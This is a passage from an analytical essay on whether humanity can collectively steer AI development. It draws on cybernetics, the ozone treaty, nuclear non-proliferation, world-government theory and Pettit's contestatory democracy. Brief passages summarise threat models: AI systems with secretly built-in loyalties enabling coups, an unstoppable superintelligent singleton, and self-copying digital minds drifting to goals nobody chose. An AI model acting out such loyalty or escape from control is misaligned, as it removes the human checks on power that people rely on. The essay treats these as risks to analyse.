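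Ashby thought his law applied to politics. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, as a regulator, "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that this still had to be tested. The figure leaves out the officials and police who multiplied what Hitler could do. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, considers applying the law to institutions and nations "more art than science". That is a fair criticism of attempts to put numbers on the law, because nobody can list all the ways AI might disturb a society. But the law still gives a reason to worry if AI creates new kinds of trouble faster than institutions develop responses.

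The responses also have to be ones that people would use. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts towards control. A government may have the legal power to close its country's largest AI company but depend too heavily on the company's taxes to use that power.

### Government as steering

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied cybernetics to the state in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, describes Deutsch's model as a loop in which a decision centre compares information about the world with memories of earlier actions and how well they worked. The centre then issues instructions, and their results return to it as new information.

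Deutsch argued that a government that cannot learn will not last. Too much power can handicap a government by making it less sensitive to what is happening around it. He suggested that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of rulers whose internal information was poor.

Four quantities affect how well such a system steers towards a moving target.

- Load is how far and how fast the situation changes.
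- Lag is the time between receiving information and acting on it.
- Gain is the size of the correction made in response to an error.
- Lead is how far ahead the system correctly predicts the target's position.

On Deutsch's account, more load or lag makes success less likely, more lead makes it more likely, and more gain helps only up to a point. Suppose an agency wants AI companies to use 100 units of computing power a month, finds them using 140, and corrects the error by changing their permits every month.

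| Gain | Start | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 140 | 120 | 110 | 105 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 80 | 110 | 95 |
| 2.2 | 140 | 52 | 158 | 31 |

With a gain of 0.5, the agency removes half the error each month. With 1.5, it overshoots, but the error still shrinks. With 2.2, each correction leaves a larger error than the one it was meant to fix. Something similar could happen if an accident led to a sweeping ban, the ban's drawbacks led to its repeal, and companies then rushed to make up for lost time.

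### Laws that take longer than the technology

Lag does the most damage when the load is heavy, that is, when AI is changing fast. If an AI capability doubles every four months, it will double nine times, or grow 512-fold, during the three years it takes to draft and pass a law. If the process took one year, the capability would grow only eightfold. Lead, the ability to anticipate change, can make up for some of the lag. If legislators wrote the three-year law for a 64-fold improvement, they would underestimate the capability by a factor of eight.

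Measured growth has been nearly this fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete about half the time, with length defined as the time human experts need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that this length had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate, it would grow about 330-fold during a three-year process.

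The European Union's AI Act took longer than three years.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |

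The original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Legislators added such duties during the negotiations, where these models became a central issue after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Almost 32 months passed between the political agreement and the date when the Commission could impose fines. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 170-fold in that time.

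This exaggerates how far the law fell behind, because a rule about documenting and testing models doesn't become 170 times less useful when the models improve. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

Regulators with existing powers can act much faster. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority blocked it under privacy law. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned within about a month. Slow legislation can therefore create powers that regulators later use quickly, provided that legislators foresee roughly which powers will be needed. During a halt, institutions could catch up while the most capable models stayed the same, but people would go on finding new uses for existing models.

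### Four requirements, applied to humanity

Chin and colleagues set four requirements for control: a working control loop, the ability to set and reset goals, requisite variety, and parts whose goals support those of the whole. Humanity has difficulty with all four. They observe that it has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that nobody deliberately designed a control loop for it.

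Chin and colleagues think humanity has some ways to set goals. The United Nations arguably acted on humanity's behalf in adopting the Sustainable Development Goals, and many countries agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. So humanity has some explicit goals, but it lacks an overall one. They suggest that the slowness of international bodies like the UN may be an advantage, because it leaves time to check whether a new goal is good for people. Setting goals slowly is compatible with the need for short lags if responses can still change quickly. For example, a treaty could keep the same limit on risk for decades but let inspectors update their tests every month.

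Their main worry about humanity's control loop is war. Armies have an incentive to let AI make decisions because their enemies might. Like earlier weapons, AI changes what armies can do, but it can also influence what they choose to do.

On variety, Chin and colleagues point to concentration in the AI industry. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for connecting business software to language models. A fault in one widely used model could therefore affect many organisations at once. Their proposed remedy draws on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began sorting the most important banks into five categories, with stricter capital requirements for the more important ones. They keep the top category empty to deter any bank from growing into it. AI companies could likewise take on heavier duties as more of society came to depend on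 them.

The fourth requirement, that the parts' goals support those of the whole, is hard to meet partly because AI can change what people want. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, turning on the algorithmic feed made their political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If AI systems select which arguments about a halt people see, they can influence the goal that the rest of the loop should serve.

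Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. Chin and colleagues note that forcing parts of a system to work together usually reduces the range of things they can do. For example, a treaty could make every country use the same inspection manual. Governments could then check one another's work more easily, but a developer who learned to evade one country's inspectors could evade them all.

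### The ozone agreements

Chin and colleagues cite the protection of the ozone layer as a working control loop on the scale of humanity. Ozone high in the atmosphere shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up and destroy the ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

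Governments acted on CFCs in stages. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, about two dozen of them agreed to cut their use of the main CFCs by half before the end of the century. They agreed to this before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund helped them pay for the change. Members could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without each country ratifying the change. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

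Companies switched to substitutes, and the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere began to fall. A 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

The loop also worked when producers broke the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

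AI shares some of the features that made this possible but lacks others.

| | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Scientists in any country can measure gases in the air | Outsiders can spot large data centres, but need access to a model to test it |
| Agreement on the goal | Almost nobody wanted a thinner ozone layer | Many people want more capable AI |
| Number of producers | A small number of chemical companies | A small number of leading AI companies and makers of advanced chips |
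| Substitutes | Available at a bearable cost | None with the same benefits |
| Reward for cheating | Cheaper foam and refrigerants | Possibly a military or economic lead |
| Load | The chemistry stayed the same | Models change within months |

Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the Montreal Protocol, but the delay was bearable because CFCs did not become more destructive in the meantime. A halt to AI development could copy the treaty's adjustable limits, trade restrictions and fund, and the small number of chip makers would make enforcement easier. Violations would be much harder to detect, however. Independent scientists detected the CFC-11 violations through atmospheric measurements, without the producers' cooperation, while AI inspectors would usually need cooperation from the companies and governments they were checking.

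### Whether any part of society can steer the rest

Some sociologists doubt that even a national government can steer a society. Mayntz, in *Steering*, traces the argument to West Germany, where enthusiasm for planning in the late 1960s gave way to disappointment. Ambitious reforms fell short because planners had poor data or mistaken theories, chose unsuitable instruments, or met resistance from officials and from the people they wanted to influence.

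The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought better planning would not solve the problem, because modern society has no centre. In his theory, politics, the economy, law and science each operate in their own terms, so one can disturb another but cannot determine how it responds. If a government taxes AI training to reduce the risk of catastrophe, for example, the tax affects companies' decisions only as a cost, whatever the government's reasons for it. Companies may pay the tax, move abroad to avoid it or train more efficiently to reduce it.

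Mayntz and the political scientist Fritz Scharpf replied that the state is still an unusually privileged participant. Even when it lets an industry regulate itself, it normally keeps the right to approve the industry's rules and to step in if they fail. Companies then compromise partly because the government could otherwise impose terms on them, an effect scholars call the "shadow of hierarchy". AI companies would have more reason to keep to a voluntary limit on training if a legislature had a binding one ready.

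The ozone agreements support this reply. Bans and trade rules changed what was legal and profitable, and chemical companies adapted. The companies did not have to share the governments' reasons for protecting the ozone layer. Luhmann's theory is more useful as a warning that a measure may produce an unintended response.

Mayntz later became more pessimistic. She now describes forceful steering towards a definite goal as an illusion, given the complexity of today's world and the conflict between states. This seems too sweeping given the ozone agreements, but they began in a less divided period, and her doubts apply strongly to a halt that the United States and China would both have to accept. She also criticises theories of steering for assuming that governments want to solve public problems, when they may mainly want to stay in power.

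### What Cybersyn did and did not show

In Chile, President Salvador Allende's government tried to put cybernetics into practice. It had taken over much of the country's industry, and in 1971 it invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a system for running the state-run companies. The system became known as Cybersyn. Beer had long thought his theory applied beyond business. In the second edition of *Brain of the Firm*, he called the title too restrictive because uses in government were already under way when the book first appeared.

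Factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. Software checked them for unusual changes, and each factory was supposed to get a chance to solve a problem before the system alerted anyone higher up. Designers also built a futuristic operations room where officials could view the results.

When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and to direct the trucks still available. This showed that better communication could shorten the lag in a crisis, even with simple technology.

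Cybersyn did not show that cybernetics could steer an economy. The operations room never came into regular use, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could test the whole loop for long. The available evidence is mixed. The historian Eden Medina describes a cement company manager who discovered a looming coal shortage and went to the mine to deal with it several days before Cybersyn's warning arrived.

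Faster computers could have fixed that delay, but they could not have settled Chileans' disagreement over whether the state should own the factories. Seibel similarly argues that political cybernetics as a whole lost momentum in the West in the 1970s partly because people did not agree on what happiness or prosperity meant. Even with a perfect system for monitoring AI training, people would still disagree about how much training to allow.

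### Feedback without a steersman

Feedback can work without anyone in charge. In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, an electrical device that changed its settings at random whenever it was out of balance, until it found a stable state. The historian of science Andrew Pickering explains in *Andy Pickering*, part of The Santiago Boys, that the device adapted to the world without understanding it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about prices. If a metal becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, though most of them never learn what caused the shortage.

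Ashby distinguished regulation, which means keeping an outcome on target despite disturbances, from control, which means choosing the target. A perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target. Prices may keep the supply of AI chips closely in line with demand, but they don't ensure that people want the models companies train on those chips. Feedback alone could even stabilise an AI race that everyone would rather stop.

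So steering needs a way to choose and change the target, but a group can do this without a single leader. *Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025) examines groups of people and AI systems with no outside authority. In one example, an AI system that manages a shared office would save energy by turning off the lights and heating, but the people working there want to be warm and able to see. Pitt and colleagues argue that such groups need agreed rules on who belongs, how to change the rules, how to monitor compliance and how to settle disputes. The members of the Montreal Protocol had most of these rules, and no single government set their targets.

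Good feedback also doesn't help an institution that cannot act on it. In *When politics dams feedback*, the political scientist Levi doubts that better feedback loops will fix bureaucracies tangled in accumulated regulations, and thinks somebody must clear the tangle first. An agency enforcing a halt might learn of a secret training run within hours and still need months of legal approvals to stop it.

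Another limit of trial and error is that people can learn to steer AI this way only as long as they can recover from their mistakes. The homeostat could try settings at random because a bad one did it almost no harm.

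## Deciding whether unified control needs a world government

A worldwide halt to AI training could fail because one country with enough computer chips continued. This might suggest that humanity could control AI only under a single authority that nobody could defy.

### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) named such an arrangement a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxes and the division of territory.

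World government is only one form a singleton could take. Bostrom also includes a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop, and a moral code that spread everywhere because people did better by following it. By the same reasoning, a treaty system could qualify if its members reliably acted together and none could break away.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines a world state more narrowly, as one that has a worldwide monopoly on organised violence and whose people accept its right to rule. A singleton needs the power, but people don't have to accept its right to rule.

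| Arrangement | Singleton? | World state? |
|---|---|---|
| An elected world government that commands all armed force | Yes | Yes |
| One country that all others obey out of fear | Yes | No, because people elsewhere reject its right to rule |
| Treaties on most major issues that no country can leave | Yes, if their members act as one decision-maker | Only if a common body has the final say over the use of force |
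| A treaty on AI alone that countries can leave | No | No |

### The argument from competition

Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could prevent arms races, stop one group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else, and keep competition from pushing societies into ways of life that nobody wants. It could also end the prisoner's dilemma between rival AI companies by forbidding all of them to train models.

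Assadi analyses the last of these dangers. He calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, as happened with the spread of farming. Such a future could still turn out well. Competition alone does not make a future evolutionary, since a society may deliberately let businesses compete. A compromise that leaves everybody partly dissatisfied does not make it evolutionary either.

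Competition could produce such a future in two ways. If technology stopped advancing, the practices that won out might last indefinitely. Competition could also change what decision-makers value, so that a later opportunity to choose came too late. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Those more devoted to their work might win more of it and multiply, until the dominant minds had goals that nobody had chosen.

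Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give their users an advantage. Countries might form it voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% today to roughly 95%.

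Strong multilateral coordination could also work. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day. They monitored one another, so they needed no outside authority.

Countries find this harder, partly because they cannot easily bind themselves to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed land to avoid fighting. The land makes that country stronger, and it may then demand more. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums and forfeit them if they broke an agreement. They might also build machines together to enforce it, but they would have to trust the design. In a 2015 contest to write deceptive software for checking nuclear warheads, the winning program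 could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let communities safely ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life as long as farmers could not reach them. A country that halted AI training might be safe from conquest if defence were easy enough, but it might still be harmed by an accident with a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

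### Testing Assadi's lower bound

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are absent. Assadi therefore multiplies three chances:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Multiplying illustrative chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 gives 0.336, or about one in three. Assadi does not endorse any particular figures.

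The chances of no coordination and no defensive advantage in the formula must be conditional. Distrust between countries could prevent both a world government and strong coordination. Suppose the overall chance of no strong coordination is 0.7, but it rises to 0.8 in worlds without a world government. The correct product is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384. The formula also assumes that humanity does not first die out or lose power to AI. If the chance of either is 10%, Assadi's adjustment lowers the original figure from 0.336 to about 0.302.

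The assumption that makes the figure a lower bound is a more serious problem. Without any of the three conditions, competition might still happen to produce an outcome people would have chosen, or weaker forms of cooperation might be enough. Countries that restrict nuclear power already resist some competitive pressure without a world government or any general system of strong coordination, and they may remain able to do so.

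A one-in-four chance of avoiding an evolutionary future without any of the conditions would reduce the 0.336 to 0.252. But the conditions only make it possible to choose. They hold in some combination with probability 0.664, and if competition still led to an evolutionary future in a tenth of those cases, the total would rise to about 0.318. So one in three is a reasonable estimate on these numbers, but not a guaranteed minimum.

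The calculation makes the danger hard to dismiss. Even someone who thought each condition 75% likely to hold, whether or not the others failed, would get a 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, chance that all three fail. It does not show that humanity needs a world government, because either of the other conditions could be enough. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising, since a world government would risk global tyranny.

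### What teams of AI agents show

Experiments by Paliskara and colleagues test on a small scale whether somebody has to be in charge. Teams of separate agents generally did worse than one agent serving everybody, both when they shared a computing budget and in other settings. In one of those other settings, four users each wanted a software fix added to a shared program before a deadline. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, and the single agent achieved 92%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%.

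In another setting, agents arranged group meals, reservations and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that completed the booking, but that agent often had not read it in time.

Putting one agent in charge was not always the best remedy. When only a designated leader could complete the booking, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 47.4% of previously failed cases, barely more than the 45.5% they achieved by trying again. When agents could not book until they had read their messages, the teams succeeded in 73.1%. In the software setting, an Opus 5 team with a leader reached 97%, and a team without one did about as well when its agents knew which fixes mattered most.

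These results support clear priorities and reliable communication more than they support world government. The single agent had no interests of its own, received every user's request and could not hold on to power afterwards. A real government might meet none of these conditions. Countries also have no experimenter to set their priorities, so they would have to agree on rules themselves, as the fishers of Alanya did.

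### Despotism and permanent mistakes

The philosopher Immanuel Kant considered a world state in the eighteenth century but eventually favoured a voluntary federation. Wendt attributes three doubts to him: nobody could enforce political authority across the planet, states would not give up their sovereignty, and a world state would be despotic. Modern technology has made worldwide enforcement more feasible, but it has also given a potential despot better tools.

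A singleton also makes mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom warns that with a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." If one country adopts a ruinous system today, its people may emigrate, copy a more successful neighbour or receive help from abroad. People under a bad singleton would have none of these options. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive.

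A single authority over the halt might wrongly ban systems that would have saved many lives, and no country could show the mistake by building them. If the authority wrongly approved a dangerous model, no country could refuse to allow it. Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within it. That would help only as long as those in charge tolerated the differences.

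Even a wise singleton would not necessarily put humanity in control. The EA Forum's entry on the term says that humanity must behave "roughly like a coherent agent" to count as a singleton. People could meet that condition by obeying a dictator, without humanity as a whole having any say.

AI could make this outcome more likely. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials. A leader could deploy AI systems openly loyal to them, somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others trusted, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself. Any of these could happen within one country, but under a world government there would be no independent country left to resist a successful coup.

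### Wendt's case that a world state will come

Wendt thinks a world state will eventually form whether or not anyone intends it, and guesses this will take 100 to 200 years. In his theory, people and groups want others to recognise them as equals and will fight for that recognition. As weapons become more destructive, states have more to lose from fighting, which pushes them through five stages.

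1. States accept no limits on what they may do to one another.
2. They recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle their disputes peacefully.
4. They defend one another against attack.
5. They give a common body final authority over organised violence.

Wendt considers the fourth stage unstable because a state could still leave, rearm and attack. Great powers have the least reason to take the last step, but he expects smaller powers to acquire more dangerous weapons or join forces until the great powers would lose more by refusing than by agreeing.

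Wendt's world state could be quite limited. Countries could keep their own armies, taxes and schools, and the state would not need a single leader. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) adds a moral argument based on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Iraqis, for example, had no say in the American decision to invade their country.

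Against Kant, Wendt argues that a despotic world state would not last, because people without equal recognition would eventually revolt. This assumes they still could. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and other security technologies could let a singleton suppress internal challenges forever, and loyal AI soldiers would make revolt harder still. Wendt's stronger reply is that the present system is also partly despotic, because independent states use violence against foreigners without having to answer to them.

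The historical evidence is mixed. Wendt cites an estimate of 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. However, the number of states rose during the twentieth century as empires broke up. In 2015 he also pointed to European integration and to governments' growing use of UN authorisation for military action. But Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 without UN authorisation.

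Wendt allows for such reversals, which makes his theory hard to disprove. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that a world state is not inevitable, because very little apart from death is beyond human choice. Even if Wendt is right, a world state that arrived in the next century would come too late to decide on a halt now.

### Unity on a single issue

Countries might instead create a common authority over AI and stay independent in everything else. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have done much the same for nuclear technology. An international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with uranium mining, and would have licensed and inspected the rest. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators, and the United States would have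 given up its bombs once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Under the American plan, it would have had to submit to inspection and stop its own weapons programme while the United States was still armed. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council did not adopt it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

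The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was less ambitious. It recognised five countries as nuclear powers and committed them to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their facilities but cannot use force against a country that defies it. Assadi notes that it relies instead on weaker incentives, such as withholding help with nuclear power.

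In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 only nine had them, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alliances and the cost of building a bomb also discouraged countries. The treaty had clear failures too. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

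Nuclear non-proliferation has restrained most countries without a world government. Whether similar restraint would be enough for AI depends on what a violator could do. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but if a single AI model could cause a worldwide catastrophe, one violation might be too many. A halt to AI training would at least have fewer actors to restrain. The leading AI companies and chip makers are so concentrated that an agreement among a handful of governments could stop most of the relevant training, though more governments would have to join as training became cheaper.

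A halt modelled on the nuclear treaty would also preserve the existing ranking of countries. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual agreement.

### International limits in late 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum on AI, but it has no power to stop a training run. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time governments have clear evidence, it may be too late to act. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026.

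The meeting's co-chairs wrote in their September summary that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead negotiations on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. Even if the talks succeed, they will produce shared priorities rather than a ban. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the common understandings will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy in September 2027.

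In 2023 OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might eventually need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called on Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Three days later, lawmakers introduced a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a law could stop American companies but would not bind Chinese ones.

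The U.S. and Chinese governments might not need to trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need to be confident that the other was complying, so the pact would depend on inspections that both accepted.

Actual talks have had a narrower aim. That same month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US & China Just Agreed On Something*, by the anonymous newsletter writer Prompt Guy (2026). The newsletter also reports that the two countries agreed to begin a regular dialogue on AI. Such a system could help one government respond to an accident in the other's country, but it would give neither the power to stop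 the other's training runs.

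## Testing whether decisions can be challenged and corrected

People who have no part in making a decision about AI may still be able to get it changed. Residents can ask a court to stop a company from building a data centre near their homes, and a borrower whose bank uses software to refuse a loan can ask for a person to review the decision. People can exercise this kind of control without a world government, and possibly without a collective will.

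### Authors and editors

Pettit defines editorial control as the power to challenge, amend or strike down what others have decided. Authorial control is the power to decide in advance what will be done, which voters exercise mainly by electing representatives. Pettit argued for a democracy with both kinds of control in his book *Republicanism* (1997) and in the chapter *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000).

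Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, links authorial and editorial control to different mistakes. Authorial control is meant to avoid overlooking good policies, while editorial control is meant to catch bad ones, such as a policy that serves only a majority or a few insiders.

The people act as editors "severally rather than collectively". Suppose a government licenses the training of a new model. A union might challenge the licence because of lost jobs, a town because of its power supply, and a group of scientists because of missing safety tests. They do not have to rank halting, licensing and racing. They only have to agree that these are proper reasons for a government to consider. Nobody has to combine their views, so no circle of majorities can arise. Pettit does not need a collective will because he thinks democracy should make governments act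 on reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, even if people weigh them differently.

Editors also have power when they change nothing. A newspaper editor who prints an article unchanged shares responsibility for it because they could have rejected it, and writers leave out what they expect the editor to cut. Similarly, an AI company might drop a risky plan because it expects to lose in court, so counting lawsuits understates how much they influence companies.

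But editorial control requires an author whose decisions make sense. Pettit argues that a people voting directly on every issue could not be such an author, because the discursive dilemma could leave its decisions with no consistent reasoning to challenge. Companies and governments are group agents that can give reasons and answer for them. So people can challenge decisions about AI even if humanity is not an agent, but whoever makes those decisions must be one.

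In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that people can share equally in controlling those in power. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, objects that the book uses two standards. One requires policy to take a direction that everyone willing to live on equal terms is actually disposed to accept. The other requires only that policy break no norm that everyone accepts. A policy could meet the second standard and still be unacceptable to everyone, because each person might hold some further principle that it violates.

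The weaker standard can also have perverse effects. A citizen who comes to support the government's policy can thereby cause the government to switch to one that the citizen still rejects. Suppose, to adapt Ingham's example to AI, that a government prefers racing to a halt and a halt to licensing. Its two citizens both accept a norm that rules out racing, and the second also accepts one that permits only licensing. The government cannot race, so it halts. The second citizen then replaces both norms with one that permits only a halt. The citizens no longer share a norm that rules out racing, so the government races.

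Ingham proves that, with three or more options, a government that always respects shared norms and never shifts in this perverse way must let one person's norms dictate its choices. Ingham would rather drop the ban on perverse shifts than reject Pettit's account. But the theorem follows from Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result on insincere voting, so editorial control still faces some of the problems of collective choice.

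### A check for decisions about AI

Pettit sets three preconditions for challenging a government by argument. People must agree on some reasons that count, know what the government is doing and how it justifies its actions, and trust the procedures for judging challenges. In practice, a challenger needs the decision-maker's reasons, a channel for objecting, an impartial forum and a power to change the result.

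The last of these is easy to overlook. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger of oligarchy* (2014) describes campaigners who persuaded the British House of Lords that a bill was insensitive to the interests of many disabled people. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to pass the bill anyway.

The table applies the four requirements to two decisions.

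| Requirement | Refusing someone a benefit with the help of AI | Training a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The law often requires them | Mostly safety reports that the company writes itself |
| Channel | An objection or appeal | Few routes for the public before any harm occurs |
| Impartial forum | A court or tribunal | Regulators in some places, but none worldwide |
| Power to change the result | A court can order payment | Some regulators can fine a company or restrict sales, but none can stop training everywhere |

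People can therefore challenge decisions about individuals much more easily than decisions about which models should exist. A halt would need a way for companies to appeal if inspectors wrongly stop their work, and for people to appeal if they think inspectors have let a dangerous model through.

### Judges, vetoes and the power to propose

Creating a forum gives power to whoever sits in it. The legal and political theorists Jeremy Waldron and Richard Bellamy object that when courts strike down laws, a few unelected judges overrule the people's representatives. *The Republican Core of the Case for Judicial Review* (Hickey, 2018) uses Pettit's theory to defend this power without claiming that judges are especially wise or virtuous.

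In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that politicians should not decide matters in which they have a personal stake. For this reason, many countries let an independent commission draw electoral boundaries. Politicians can also exploit a single horrific crime to win support for harsher sentences that do nothing to reduce crime. Pettit proposes that a commission of experts and members of the public set sentencing guidelines, while parliament keeps ultimate control. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has a similar conflict of interest when it judges whether their models are safe.

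This reply depends on people also being able to challenge the experts. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, suggests appointing experts through open procedures, requiring them to give reasons, and allowing protest in the courts, the media and the streets. AI safety is a hard case because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that make them.

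Another objection is that every extra forum gives somebody a chance to block change. Pettit concedes that the United States often suffers from gridlock, but tentatively blames the way it divides power. Members of Congress can vote as they like on each bill, so a lobby may need to win over only a few. In Australia, most legislators in the governing party must support the prime minister or risk bringing down the government, yet the country has independent courts, an electoral commission and an anti-corruption body. International decisions about AI are more like the American case, because each government answers to different people and can usually refuse to sign an agreement.

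Who gains from delay depends on whether companies may train models by default. If they may, a successful challenge to a rule against training lets them continue, but if they need a licence first, a successful challenge to the licence stops them from starting.

*Freedom and political form* makes a more basic criticism, that Pettit's theory leaves out the people as an actor that can transform society. On this view, challengers can block proposals but cannot make their own. Pettit replies that forums often produce new proposals as the two sides negotiate. He also cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who found that the Victorian state improved factories and emigrant ships mainly because publicised abuses caused outrage, not because voters elected reformers. So challengers can start reforms, but officials still have to write them. A government would have to draft a treaty, for example, before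 anyone could appeal against its terms.

### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions about people, who notice 500 of them, appeal against 100 and win 60 of those appeals. The system therefore corrects 6% of its errors.

| Change | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| People notice every error | 12% |
| People appeal against every error they notice | 30% |
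| People win every justified appeal | 10% |

The appeal rate has the most room to rise, and it can be very low. In 2023, when private Medicare plans in the United States refused to approve treatment in advance, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the time, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Nearly 82% of those appeals fully or partly succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't conclude that 82% of all refusals were wrong.

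If the number of decisions grew but the forum's capacity did not, the forum would correct a smaller share of errors. With ten times as many decisions and the same error rate, there would be 10,000 errors and 1,000 appeals. If the forum could still hear only 100 appeals, it would correct 60 errors, or 0.6%, and further appeals would only lengthen the queue. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have the same concern, because existing appeals and audits are designed for a human pace. A human caseworker handles hundreds of decisions, while an AI system can process millions.

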